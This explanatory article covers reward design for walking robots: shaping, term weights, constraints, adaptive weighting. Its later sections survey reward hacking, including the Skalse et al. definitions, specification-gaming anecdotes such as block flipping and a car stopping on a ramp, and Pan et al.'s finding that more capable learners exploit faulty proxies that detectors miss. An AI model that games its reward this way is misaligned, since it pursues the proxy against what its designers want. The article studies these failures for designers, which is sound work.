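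The potentials sped up learning only marginally. All three versions reached similar performance within 1,000 rounds of training, or about half an hour. But results varied less from run to run with potentials, where the variance between the ten runs ended at 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for the baseline alone.

The larger difference appeared when they multiplied the weight of one shaping term at a time by factors from 0.1 to 10. The baseline reward changed little with potentials, but with direct shaping, a high weight made the robot pursue the shaping term at the expense of the task. The term for an upright body harmed performance most, because a runner's torso naturally sways and leans into turns.

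The robot's body height differed in the same way at the normal weights. With direct shaping, the robot ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the height in the formula. With the potential, it averaged 0.639 metres. The potential had guided the robot towards a reasonable posture without fixing its final posture.

Potentials also corrected a fault in the gait. Robots trained on the baseline reward alone turned their legs inward and often fell in fast turns. Jeon and colleagues think this stance helped the robots avoid falling sideways early in training and then persisted. Adding the potentials removed the stance and slightly raised the baseline reward, so the stance was probably a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves although a better one exists. Shaping of this kind can help a learner avoid local optima, but a true potential could not have made another stance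 better if turned-in legs had been the best way to earn the baseline reward.

Strictly, these were not true potentials. Jeon and colleagues found that the discount in the formula made training unstable, so they set γ to 1 in the shaping terms while keeping 0.99 for the return. They accept that this gives up the guarantee, but the amount is small and easy to work out:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + 0.01Φ(s′)

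The part in brackets is a true potential-based reward. The remainder is direct shaping at a hundredth of the strength. The upright-body term had a weight of 5 in the direct version and 1 in the potential version, so its remainder is only 1/500 as strong as the direct term. Even at ten times the normal weight, the remainder is small compared with the weight of 10 on speed.

The study covers one robot, in simulation, with three shaping terms, but it gives a practical reason to use potential-based shaping. An engineer can set the weight several times too high or too low and still get a usable gait.

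### Rewarding means as if they were ends

A potential measures how promising a state is. Direct shaping gives the learner the potential itself as a reward. A theorem in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how badly this can turn out.

Their example is the three-state loop from Van Roy's lecture notes, with rewards of 0 in the common state, −1 in the intermediate state and M, here 20, at the goal. The learner has two actions:

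- *Move* leads from the common state to the intermediate state with a small probability ε, and otherwise leaves the learner where it is. From the intermediate state it always leads to the goal.
- *Stay* keeps the learner in the common or the intermediate state.

From the goal, either action leads back to the common state. If ε is 1/100, the wait in the common state averages 100 steps, as in the earlier calculation, and a full loop averages 102.

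In that calculation, replacing the −1 with a reward of 1 made the learner stay in the intermediate state permanently. A much smaller reward is enough. If the designer sets it to x, a learner that always moves averages (x + 20)/102 per step, and a learner that stays in the intermediate state averages x. Staying is better once x exceeds 20/101, or about 0.2, which is one hundredth of the goal's reward. This threshold is low because the learner waits so long in the common state. If that wait averaged 15 steps instead of 100, x would have to exceed 1.25.

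Marklund and colleagues study what happens when a designer confuses *reward* with *value*. The value of a state reflects all the reward that the best policy can expect from there on. Relative to the common state, the intermediate state has a value of about 18.6 and the goal 19.8, which are close because a single step from the intermediate state is certain to reach the goal. The intermediate state's true reward is −1, but a proxy made of 93 per cent true reward and 7 per cent value gives it 0.93 × (−1) + 0.07 × 18.6, or about 0.37, and the learner stays there.

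Their theorem, which Van Roy's notes also state, covers any fixed share of value. In the appendix to their 2025 version, Marklund and colleagues give sufficient conditions. For a share of 1 per cent, these conditions are a goal reward above 90,000 and an average wait of more than 300 steps.

The same values do no harm when used as a potential. With γ = 1, the learner receives an extra 18.6 for entering the intermediate state and 1.2 for going on to the goal, then loses 19.8 for returning to the common state, so the extra rewards around the loop add up to zero. Staying in the intermediate state brings no extra reward, so the learner still gets −1 for every step there and does better to move on.

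According to Marklund and colleagues, two properties make an environment sensitive to this mistake:

- Some states give a high reward but the learner can't visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and the learner can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

Steady walking mostly lacks the first property, because a robot can earn the reward for speed at every step. A robot that has to climb onto a box once per attempt is closer to the example. If it is rewarded for standing ready at the foot of the box, it could stay there instead of climbing.

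The theorem applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general one to future work. They also expect their definition of the mistake to be too strict in practice, since a real proxy is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The theorem therefore shows that a slight error can be disastrous, but not how often this happens.

### Penalties that should change the gait

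Jeon and colleagues turned only the terms for posture, height and leg position into potentials. They left the penalties on torque and abrupt commands in the baseline because limiting both was part of the goal.

A penalty on effort doesn't have the potential form. A robot that walks in a circle back to its starting state uses energy on every step, and nothing later in the lap cancels the penalties. A designer could give a torque penalty the potential form by including the latest torques in the state and setting the potential to minus the sum of their squares. With γ = 1, the robot would then lose reward when its torques rose and get the same amount back when they fell. A robot that held a constant high torque would receive no penalty after the first step, so the penalty would no longer discourage wasted energy.

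Effort and smoothness penalties are meant to change the best policy. With the weights for small four-legged robots, the torque penalty made a gentle gait score higher than one that matched the commanded speed exactly. A potential-based reward could not have reversed that order. The theorem lets designers add guidance without choosing its weight precisely, but it can't stop these penalties from changing the best policy, so designers still have to decide how much speed or accuracy to give up for a gentler gait.

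## How the terms trade off against one another

The relative weights in a composite reward determine how its terms trade off. If one term rewards matching a target speed and another penalizes effort, the ratio of their weights determines how much speed error a robot will accept to save a given amount of effort. Doubling every weight doesn't change this tradeoff, because the ratios stay the same.

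Even with fixed weights, how much speed a robot should give up to reduce torque depends on how closely it is already tracking the commanded speed. The reward for small four-legged robots gives speed tracking a weight of 1.5 and subtracts 0.0002 for each unit of squared torque. A robot that exerts 10 Nm at each of its 12 joints receives a penalty of 0.24 per step, and reducing every joint to 9 Nm would cut that penalty by about 0.046. If the robot is moving at exactly the commanded speed, the reduction increases its total reward as long as it slows the robot by less than 0.088 m/s. If the robot is already 0.2 m/s too slow, it can lose only another 0.022 m/s before the total reward falls, because the tracking curve is steeper there.

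The weights also differ between robots. For the G1 humanoid, Sabatini and colleagues put a weight of 1 on speed and 0.00000015 on the squared torque of the knees. Relative to the speed weight, this torque weight is about 900 times smaller than on the small robots, so a G1 knee must exert about 30 times as much torque to receive the same penalty.

Engineers normally fix the prices before training. Mousa, Rachman and colleagues (2026), in *PROMO*, instead trained one policy that takes them as an input, so that an operator can change them without retraining. The operator divides a total of 1 among tracking, stability and efficiency. The researchers ran a physical Unitree Go2 through the same recorded commands with four settings, five times each, and report these averages:

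| Setting | Position error (m) | Energy (J per metre) | Peak tilt (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.534 | 124.6 | 0.196 |
| 0.8 on tracking | 0.405 | 169.6 | 0.281 |
| 0.8 on stability | 0.538 | 132.4 | 0.158 |
| 0.8 on efficiency | 0.624 | 102.3 | 0.187 |

Compared with equal shares, the tracking setting reduced the position error by 24 per cent but used 36 per cent more energy. On a faster route, however, the robot strayed further with the tracking setting (1.19 metres) than with the stability setting (0.92 metres). The tracking term rewards the robot for matching a commanded speed from moment to moment, not for ending up in the right place.

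Mousa and colleagues did not let the operator adjust the terms for foot air time, equal use of the feet and posture. Their robot fell in 6 per cent of runs in a demanding simulated test. Versions that handled these terms differently, for example by removing them or making them a fourth setting for the operator, fell in up to 21.8 per cent.

### When standing still pays

Suppose that speed tracking has a weight of 1 and follows the usual curve, exp(−(speed error)² / 0.25), and that walking incurs penalties of 0.4 per step at any speed, while standing incurs none.

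| Commanded speed | Reward for standing still | Reward for walking at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0.02 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.60 |
| 0.3 m/s | 0.70 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.60 |

The robot gets more reward for walking when the commanded speed is high and for standing still when it is low. The two rewards are equal at a command of about 0.36 metres per second. A robot trained on a mixture of speeds could ignore every command below that speed and still collect a high return.

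An engineer could reduce the penalties for walking until they total less than 0.30 per step, but the gait might then become rougher at every speed. Halving the width of the curve also works, since standing still under the slow command then earns only 0.24. But standing still under the fast command then earns about a ten-millionth, so a policy early in training would get almost no credit for starting to move. Liang and colleagues avoided both problems by widening the curve in proportion to the commanded speed, so that standing still earns 5 per cent of the weight at every speed.

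When a robot's target speed is very low, the speed term barely favours walking over standing still, so other terms have to reward stepping. *ECO* trained BRUCE, a humanoid 70 centimetres tall, to walk at 0.1 metres per second. The speed term has a weight of 1.2, and a motionless robot receives 90 per cent of that, so walking earns only 0.11 more than standing. Most of the incentive to walk comes from other terms, which give up to 1.2 for putting the feet down on schedule and also reward lifting them to a set height.

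A penalty can also be shaped so that it stays small for necessary movement. *S2M-Trek* (2026) describes a robot with wheels on its legs that carries loose balls on a plate. The balls have to move a little horizontally for the robot to travel, but vertical movement is a sign that a ball is bouncing. The reward therefore subtracts 0.05 times the square of a ball's horizontal speed and 0.25 times its vertical speed. At 0.2 metres per second, the penalties are 0.002 for horizontal movement and 0.05 for vertical movement.

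### When ending the episode pays

A reward that is negative at every step can teach a robot to fall on purpose, because falling ends the episode. Agents can also learn other ways to end an episode early. Irpan repeats a colleague's story about training an agent to move around a room. Leaving the room ended the episode without a penalty. Inside, penalties were common and rewards were hard to reach, so the agent learned to leave at once and finish with a reward of zero. Irpan heard the story second-hand and had seen no video of it, but such a reward does favour leaving.

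The usual fix is an alive bonus, like the one in Fu and colleagues' reward. In *Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy*, Mahankali, Lee and colleagues (2024) penalized a Unitree Go1 for its estimated power use at every step and added a bonus of 200, so this term was positive whenever the robot used less than 200 watts.

An alive bonus can create a new problem by rewarding idleness. If the robot would stay up either way, the bonus adds the same amount to walking and to standing. But a beginner that tries to walk often falls, and then it loses all the future bonuses. Suppose that walking earns 0.6 per step and standing earns 0.02, as under the fast command, and that a walking beginner has a 1 per cent chance of falling at each step. With a discount of 0.99, the expected returns are:

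| | Walking beginner | Standing still |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 30 | 2 |
| Bonus of 1 per step | 80 | 102 |

With the bonus, the beginner gets more reward by standing still than by walking. Once its chance of falling drops to 0.1 per cent per step, walking is worth 146 and standing still 102. But a robot that has settled on standing gets no practice at walking, so it may never become that steady. A large penalty for falling has the same drawback. In an episode without a time limit, a bonus of 1 per step is equivalent, with this discount, to a penalty of 100 for a fall.

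Reward functions used in practice can give a robot a lot of reward for standing still. *SteadyTray* (2026), which trains a humanoid to carry a tray, gives 1 per step for staying up and at most 1 for matching the commanded speed. A robot told to walk straight ahead at 1 metre per second can also get 1.5 for not turning and 0.65 for keeping its torso steady and upright, all without taking a step. Standing still therefore earns about three quarters of the maximum from these terms. Whether the robot gets stuck standing still depends on how soon it discovers that walking earns the remaining quarter.

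### Errors that cost almost nothing

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes two faults caused by penalties set at or near zero. It is a case study of one simulated humanoid, 1.91 metres tall, with one training run and no physical robot.

The first fault appeared when the humanoid was supposed to stand still. It crept forward on every such command. Its reward used the standard tracking curve, which takes off very little for a slow drift. Bora proves that a curve of this shape can't hold a robot exactly still if drifting brings any advantage in proportion to speed, such as easier balance. Let v be the speed of the drift, σ the width of the curve and g(v) everything else that drifting adds to the return. The robot then maximises

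f(v) = exp(−v²/σ²) + g(v)

The curve peaks at v = 0, so its slope there is zero and the slope of f equals the slope of g. If g is rising at that point, f is too, and a slight drift scores higher than standing still.

For example, if g(v) = 0.4v and σ = 0.5, the reward is highest at a drift of about 0.05 metres per second. Making the tracking weight ten times as large would reduce this drift to about 0.005, but the effort and smoothness terms would then count only a tenth as much relative to tracking.

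Bora instead subtracted a penalty proportional to the absolute speed, λ|v|, whenever the command was to stand. The penalty's slope is λ even at very low speeds, so f falls as the robot starts to move, provided λ is larger than the slope of g. With a weight of 1.5, the measured drift was 0.01 to 0.04 metres per second.

The second fault was that the waist stayed at its 45-degree limit on every step. Bora had removed the penalty on waist rotation for rough terrain, following a set-up designed for a robot that turns with its hips. Without that penalty, the joint's angle depended on whatever slight advantage twisting gave in the other reward terms, and only the mechanical stop limited the twist.

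An engineer who watched only the training log would have kept the twisted policy, which fell in 2.8 per cent of episodes and had a total reward of 27.4, compared with 5.3 per cent and 25.7 for the corrected one. The totals come from different reward formulas, so they are not strictly comparable. In the final version, the robot receives a target angle for its waist and earns reward for matching it. Bora recommends giving every joint the policy controls either a target or a penalty.

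### Compromises that no weights select

Vamplew and colleagues pointed out that some compromises are never optimal, however the reward terms are weighted. Suppose a fast gait scores 1 for speed and 0 for smoothness, a smooth gait scores 0 and 1, and a balanced gait scores 0.45 for both. As the engineer shifts weight from speed to smoothness, the best gait switches from fast to smooth when the weights are equal, and the balanced gait is never the best.

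A robot could also alternate between the two extreme gaits, spending half its time in each. It would average 0.5 for speed and 0.5 for smoothness, both higher than the balanced gait's scores. But these averages don't measure how well the robot walks on each part of a trip. An owner who wants a cup of coffee carried across the room would not accept a smooth walk for half the way and a violent one for the rest.

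Mousa and colleagues acknowledge that their adjustable policy has this limitation, because it still adds up weighted scores. *ECO* may have run into it too. The researchers tried nine weights on energy, from 0.001 to 0.1, and kept the rest of the reward fixed. Low weights did not save energy, and high ones made the robot so unstable that it often fell. No weight gave a satisfactory balance. A gap between the available gaits would explain this, but so would ordinary training difficulties.

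### Limits beside a few rewards

Engineers can replace some of the penalties in the reward with limits. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) kept three reward terms, for tracking, torque and smoothness, and turned the other requirements into 11 constraints. Six limit how often something undesirable happens. For example, parts of the robot other than its feet may touch something on at most 2.5 per cent of steps. The other five limit averages, such as the average speed at which the feet slide while on the ground.

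The training algorithm maximises

J + Σ log(dₖ − Jₖ) / t

J is the expected return from the three rewards, Jₖ is the expected discounted total of cost k, dₖ is the limit on that cost, and t is a constant, here 100. The logarithm acts as a barrier. When the cost is 1 below its limit, each extra unit of cost reduces the objective at a rate of 0.01. When the cost is 0.01 below its limit, the rate is 1. A constraint therefore has little effect on the objective while the robot is well within the limit, but the effect rises steeply as the robot gets closer to it.

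An untrained robot breaks most of the limits, which makes its margins negative, and the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. Kim and colleagues therefore move any broken limit to just beyond the robot's current level and tighten it as the robot improves.

Researchers trained six four-legged robots and the two-legged Atlas in simulation, with masses from 11 to 135 kilograms. The only reward weight they changed between robots was the one on torque, but they also adapted several limits to each robot's size and shape. Two of the four-legged robots then walked on real slippery slopes, stairs and loose planks. In about 25 minutes of outdoor data from one of them, its joints exceeded their permitted angles, speeds and torques on less than 1 per cent of steps, within the 2.5 per cent allowed.

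Kim and colleagues tuned a conventional reward with 12 terms for their robot Raibo, then used it to train ANYmal C, which is about twice as heavy. ANYmal C followed commands much less well and held its hips far from the intended pose. The terms had different sizes on the heavier robot, so the same weights no longer balanced them in the same way. When the team used constraints, performance carried over to ANYmal C.

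They also worked through a small example in which a robot must stop bumping its body, stop slipping and trot. Tuning the weights took nine rounds of training. A slip weight of 10,000 reduced slipping but cut the speed reward from 0.96 to 0.78, so they lowered the weight to 1,000. Adding a weight for trotting then made the slipping slightly worse again. When they used limits instead, they needed only three rounds, one per requirement. This is a single example from the method's own designers, and they raised the weights in hundredfold steps, which a more experienced tuner might have avoided.

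*ECO* limited the energy that BRUCE could use and how far its movements could depart from left-right symmetry. Its algorithm adjusts the weight on energy during training. The weight starts at zero, rises while the robot uses more than its limit and falls when it uses less. The limit for walking at 0.1 metres per second was 60 joules over 24 seconds, or 2.5 watts. On the physical robot, at about 0.12 metres per second, the motors used an average of 1.7 watts, compared with 3.9 watts for a policy trained with a fixed energy penalty.

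Adding limits on self-collision, foot speed at contact and foot clearance made training worse. The robot fell sooner and never met the self-collision limit. The researchers suggest that a humanoid has fewer acceptable ways to move than a four-legged robot, so many limits at once leave little room for learning. But Kim and colleagues' simulated Atlas met all 11 of its limits, so having two legs can't alone explain the failure. The two studies used different robots, constraints and algorithms. *ECO* also kept 12 weighted reward terms, so its limits removed the need to choose a weight for energy but left most of the other weights in place.

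### Task first, energy second

An engineer may want a robot to save energy only when doing so doesn't slow it down. No finite weight expresses this strict priority. Mahankali and colleagues address this with an algorithm called Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), which searches for the policy that uses the least energy among those that do the task as well as possible.

Nobody knows in advance how well the task can be done, so the algorithm trains two policies. One learns from the task reward alone and serves as a benchmark. The other learns from

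α × task reward − energy cost

If the second policy falls behind the benchmark on the task, α rises and energy matters less. If it does better, α falls.

In simulation, the researchers trained a Go1 to run as fast as possible. It reached 2.86 metres per second with EIPO. With a standard algorithm, it reached 2.12 without an energy penalty and between 1.37 and 1.64 with eight fixed penalties. On the physical robot, the EIPO policy reached about 2.5 metres per second and was still accelerating when the run ended, while a policy with a fixed penalty reached 1.5. The researchers judged the standard policy without a penalty too unsafe to try there.

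Adding a lower-priority energy term should at best leave speed unchanged, yet the policy trained with one was 0.74 metres per second faster than the policy trained on speed alone. The speed-only policy must therefore have fallen well short of the best possible speed. The energy term seems to have helped the robot learn, perhaps because its weight changed during training, as Mahankali and colleagues suggest. Part of the benefit may come from better exploration, and that part would shrink with a better learning algorithm.

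The priority also had a drawback on flat ground, where EIPO followed slow commands more accurately than the best fixed weight but used more energy. On rough ground, it used less energy and followed commands at least as accurately.

### Weights that respond to danger

All these policies learned in simulation, where falls are harmless. A 60-kilogram robot that learns on a real floor has to stay within its limits both during training and afterwards. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, present ROGER, a method that recalculates the reward weights at every time step. Their robot received rewards for forward speed and penalties for roll and pitch, with a limit of 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) on each angle.

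The method divides each estimated tilt by its limit and squares the result. These squares become the weights on the penalties, and speed gets whatever remains of a total of 1. For example, with an estimated roll of 0.1 radians and a pitch of 0.04:

- Roll: (0.1 / 0.2)² = 0.25
- Pitch: (0.04 / 0.2)² = 0.04
- Speed: 1 − 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.71

If either tilt reaches 0.2, the weight on speed falls to zero and the robot learns only to straighten up. The estimates allow for the random variation the robot adds to its movements to explore. Because a walking body sways, the weights also change within each stride, and speed counts for less when the body leans most.

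In simulation, the robot reached 0.6 metres per second, as fast as one trained on speed alone, and exceeded a tilt limit once in 50,000 time steps. The robot trained on speed alone tilted by more than 30 degrees. A robot trained with a carefully chosen fixed penalty also exceeded the limit very rarely, but reached only about 0.3 metres per second.

The physical robot, a Unitree B1, then learned to walk from scratch in five trials of almost an hour each, without a fall. It moved at 0.1 metres per second after about ten minutes and 0.3 after about forty. A wheeled frame with ropes followed it in case it fell, but the researchers kept the ropes slack so that they didn't hold it up.

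The learning problem was easier than usual because a built-in rhythm generator drove the legs, the policy controlled eight joints, and the sideways hip joints were fixed. The method's partial guarantees assume that the robot responds gently to small changes and that the best gait has almost no penalty. A simulated one-legged hopper broke both assumptions. It travelled 20 per cent further and used 57 per cent less torque than with the default reward, but Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong could no longer guarantee that it wouldn't fall.

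### What the designer still has to choose

Limits have physical units, which makes them easier to discuss than weights. An engineer who wants the feet to rise at least 7 centimetres can write down that number. But the robot's specifications settle only some of the limits, and someone has to choose the rest. Kim and colleagues took the limits on joint speed and torque from the robots' description files, but they set the range of Atlas's hips after watching videos of it online. *ECO* set the energy limit for BRUCE by training policies with limits of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 joules and choosing the lowest at which the robot stayed up about as long as before.

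The designer must also decide whether a limit applies to an average or to every step. Suppose an owner wants the fastest gait with a smoothness of at least 0.45. If the limit applies to the average, a robot can use the fast gait for 55 per cent of the time and the smooth one for the rest. It then meets the limit exactly and scores 0.55 for speed, which beats the balanced gait. If the limit applies to every step, the fast gait is ruled out and the balanced gait is the fastest one allowed.

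A limit on frequency falls between the two. Kim and colleagues' robots made 100 decisions a second, so a limit of 2.5 per cent still allows the body to touch something on two or three of those decisions every second.

Terms that remain in the reward still need weights. When Kim and colleagues changed the shape of the tracking term and reset its weights, Raibo's tracking error fell by 26 per cent and its torque use rose by 19 per cent under the same constraints. Giving speed strict priority over energy use removes the need to weight the two against each other, but it rules out any loss of speed, however much energy that would save. Few owners of a battery-powered robot would accept this without exception. Mahankali and colleagues themselves added a limit when they trained a policy for a wide range of commands, ending any episode in which the robot drew more than 800 watts, because fast commands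 otherwise triggered the real machine's emergency stop.

The right limit can also depend on the terrain. *ECO* notes that a low foot lift saves energy on a flat floor, while stairs require a higher one. It suggests relaxing the energy limit when the robot expects to climb, which would mean choosing a limit for each kind of terrain and giving the robot a way to recognise each one.

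## How learners exploit a badly chosen reward

Weights and limits determine a robot's reward, but a designer rarely knows in advance which behaviour will maximise it. Training sometimes raises the reward while the behaviour gets worse, as with the boat that circled in a lagoon and the bicycle that circled its starting point. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of this problem.

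They compare a proxy reward with the true reward. The two are *hackable* if there are policies A and B such that

J_proxy(B) > J_proxy(A) and J_true(B) < J_true(A)

where J is a policy's expected return. A learner that moves from A to B does better on the number that guides its training and worse on what the designer wants. If no such policies exist, the proxy is *unhackable*, and raising its return can never lower the true return.

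"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy reward is 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms, cleaning only the attic earns 1, while cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen earns 0. This proxy is hackable because it ranks the worse result higher. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable. It sometimes scores two results equally when the owner prefers one, but it never scores the worse one higher.

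A proxy can also ignore some differences in value and remain unhackable. If the three rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because it gives more reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the kitchen.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

In these examples the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A policy in training usually acts partly at random, and training shifts the probabilities a little at a time. Take the proxy that leaves out only the kitchen, and suppose the robot can clean each room with any probability:

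| | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Always cleans the kitchen, and the attic half the time | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Cleans only the attic, 60 per cent of the time | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The proxy now prefers the worse policy, so it has become hackable.

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward unhackable if no change of policy raises the proxy return while lowering the true return. They prove that if every random policy is possible, an unhackable proxy must either give all policies the same return, which leaves the learner nothing to learn from, or rank them exactly as the true reward does. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If policies are pictured as points on a map, the return under each reward rises steadily in one direction. Unless the two directions are the same, some small change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers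 the true one.

Restricting the set of policies helps only if it prevents steps in the harmful direction. The theorem still holds for the set of all policies with close to the best return, and for the set of all nearly deterministic policies. With a finite list of policies, a step in the harmful direction may not lead to another policy on the list. If at least two policies on the list behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

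Potential-based shaping passes this strict test because it doesn't change the ranking of policies, but ordinary walking rewards fail it. A gentle gait scored higher than a forceful one with the torque weight for small four-legged robots, but lower with ANYmal's weight. Each reward is therefore a hackable proxy for the other, although engineers have trained usable gaits with both.

The definition does not measure harm, so a tiny misranking counts as much as a disastrous one. Undervaluing an excellent policy counts just as much, even if the learner would never have found that policy. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their proofs also cover only environments with a finite number of states, whereas a robot's joint angles vary continuously.

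### Telling a bad reward from a bad simulator or a stuck learner

When a robot moves in an absurd way, the reward may be wrong, the simulator may allow something real physics wouldn't, or the learner may have stopped at a poor solution. An engineer can start by comparing the reward for the absurd behaviour with what the intended behaviour would earn in the same simulator. If the intended behaviour would earn more, the learner has stopped at a poor solution. If it would earn less, the engineer can check whether the absurd behaviour would still earn its reward under accurate physics. The reward is at fault if it would, and the simulator is at fault if it wouldn't.

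In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one. To encourage lifting, they based the reward on the height of the red block's bottom face. Irpan reports that in one failure the arm tipped the block over instead of picking it up. Turning a 4-centimetre-tall block upside down raises the face that was on the bottom as much as lifting the block 4 centimetres, without requiring a grasp.

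A real arm could also flip the block, so more accurate simulated physics would not remove the fault. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, suggest a fuller description of success, in which the red block is upright and its bottom face lines up with the top of the blue block. However, the learner may also have got stuck on flipping. If the reward kept rising with height, or if stacking earned much more than lifting, a proper grasp would have earned more than the flip in the end.

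Fixing one fault in a reward function can expose another. Irpan heard of a simulated hand that was rewarded for driving in a nail. It punched the nail in without using the hammer. The researchers added a reward for picking up the hammer, and the hand then picked up the hammer and threw it at the nail. Irpan had not seen video of this, but he found it plausible.

Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated walker, from Code Bullet's *AI Learns to Walk* (2019), that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which they attribute to a simulator bug. The slide would presumably fail on a real floor, so a reward for forward movement may be sensible there. But they add that real systems have similar gaps, because designers make assumptions they never think to check.

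The rule that ends an episode can also keep a learner from exploiting the reward. In a standard test for simulated humanoids, the robot has to move forward as fast as possible, and the episode ends if its torso drops below a set height. Dharna and colleagues describe work published in 2024 in which a team led by Batra removed the height rule. The team's algorithm looked for many different gaits and sorted them by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The researchers had assumed that the robot couldn't move with its feet off the ground nearly all the time. But the humanoid fell over at once and propelled itself on its hips, with its torso, hands and feet off the ground.

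This case is weaker evidence of reward hacking than it looks. The team removed the height rule out of curiosity, and the algorithm was searching for unusual gaits, so an ordinary learner might not have found this one. The case does show that the height rule, not the reward for speed, had required the robot to walk on two feet, although the rule's stated purpose was to save computing time and make learning easier. An earlier six-legged robot, trained with an evolutionary algorithm, also learned to move without its feet, by flipping onto its back.

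Dharna and colleagues acknowledge that the line between a flawed reward and a flawed environment is fuzzy. When *StarCraft II* agents ran out of bounds so that the built-in player would fight for them, the researchers changed the boundary. If they had penalised the agents instead, the collection would have listed the case as a flawed reward. In walking, ending the episode when the robot falls can have much the same effect as subtracting reward for the fall, so an engineer can often choose whether to fix the environment or the reward.

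HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that can move only forwards or backwards, provides an example of a stuck learner. Its reward is its speed. Irpan shows a run in which it learned to travel on its back, and he guesses how this came about:

- Falling forward earned more than standing still, so the robot learned to fall.
- A burst of force during the fall produced a backflip and slightly more reward.
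- Once the robot was landing on its back every time, pushing itself along in that position was easier to learn than getting up and running.

Running on its feet would have earned more, so the reward ranked the two gaits correctly. The MIT Humanoid's turned-in legs were probably a milder case of the same problem.

The same robot has also exploited its simulator. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which HalfCheetah learned to cartwheel and scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator. A robot stuck on its back needs more exploration or a better algorithm, but a better algorithm would probably make the cartwheeling problem worse. To fix that, the engineer has to change the physics or the reward.

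### How often it happens

Irpan writes that "Reward hacking is the exception" and that learners get stuck in poor local optima much more often. But Dharna and colleagues write that creativity, "and even mischief", is the rule for AI agents. Neither statement is based on a count of cases. Irpan was describing his and his colleagues' experience with the algorithms of 2018.

The 2026 collection contains 26 accounts of work by more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new and come from the scientists themselves, and the rest come from interviews and publications. The editors looked for surprising behaviour that appeared while researchers were working on something else, and mostly left out tests designed to provoke misconduct. Some accounts describe successes, such as a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, and a few don't involve reinforcement learning.

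The twenty-six accounts in this collection can't show how often reward hacking happens, because nobody knows how many projects produced no story. The rate could be one project in ten or one in ten thousand. The collection also underrepresents the failure Irpan considers more common, in which a robot learns to shuffle and never improves. That result is dull, and the robot's designer is likely to change a setting and start again without telling anyone. Stuck learners could therefore outnumber reward hackers by a hundred to one, and the collection could look the same.

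Accounts of learners exploiting a reward prove that particular failures are possible, and they usually explain how those failures happen. They also show that experienced researchers did not foresee these failures. An engineer can use the accounts as a list of things to check, such as whether a learner can collect the same reward twice or move the object from which the software measures distance. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 examples by 2020.

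The balance between the two problems may also change as algorithms improve. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight error in the reward, where a poorer one would have learned something closer to what the designer intended.

### What happens when learners get better

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this idea on four simulated tasks, none of which involved a walking robot. The learner controlled a few cars in traffic, set social-distancing rules during an epidemic, gave insulin to a patient with diabetes, or flew a plane in the Atari game *Riverraid*. The researchers wrote nine faulty proxies, of three kinds:

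- *Misweighting* uses the right quantities with the wrong weights. One traffic proxy penalised lane changes too little.
- *Ontological* errors use a different quantity to represent the same idea, such as the average speed of traffic in place of commuting time.
- Errors of *scope* measure the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. One proxy counted speed only near the point where cars merged.

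Walking rewards can have all of these faults. A torque weight copied from a much heavier robot is a misweighting. A penalty on mechanical work that ignores motor heat is an ontological error. A position reward that covers only the last instant of an episode has too narrow a scope.

Pan and colleagues made learners more capable mainly by enlarging their neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The true reward dropped for five of the nine proxies. In four of those cases it dropped suddenly, when the network reached a certain size and the learner switched to a different kind of behaviour.

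In one traffic task, the learner controlled a car joining a highway from a ramp, and the reward was the average speed of all the cars. With smaller networks the car merged, which slowed the others a little, but with larger networks it stopped on the ramp. Suppose there are 20 cars, and merging slows them all from 20 metres per second to 18. If the car on the ramp stops instead, the other 19 keep moving at 20 and the average speed is 19. Stopping therefore earns a higher reward than merging, even though the car on the ramp never completes its trip.

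Only one of the four misweighted proxies led to a drop in true reward, compared with three of the four ontological proxies and the one proxy with an error of scope. Choosing the wrong quantity may be worse than choosing the wrong weight, but nine proxies are too few to establish this. The result also depends on how capability is measured. With a misweighted proxy in *Riverraid*, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training did, after an early period in which proxy and true reward rose together.

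The researchers also let the learner control the cars' acceleration more finely. The proxy reward stayed about the same, but the true reward fell. In the epidemic, more testing gave the learner better information, but the true reward fell slightly.

One of the five drops in true reward is debatable. In the diabetes task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues measured the true reward by the cost to a patient with little money, so they counted this as a failure, but a patient who put health first would call it an improvement.

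A designer would have had little warning of these failures. In most of the tasks, the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated even after training. The researchers also built detectors that compared a new policy's actions with those of a trusted one. A useful detector should nearly always score a bad policy higher than an acceptable one, and guessing would do so half the time. Each detector did so less than 60 per cent of the time on at least one task.

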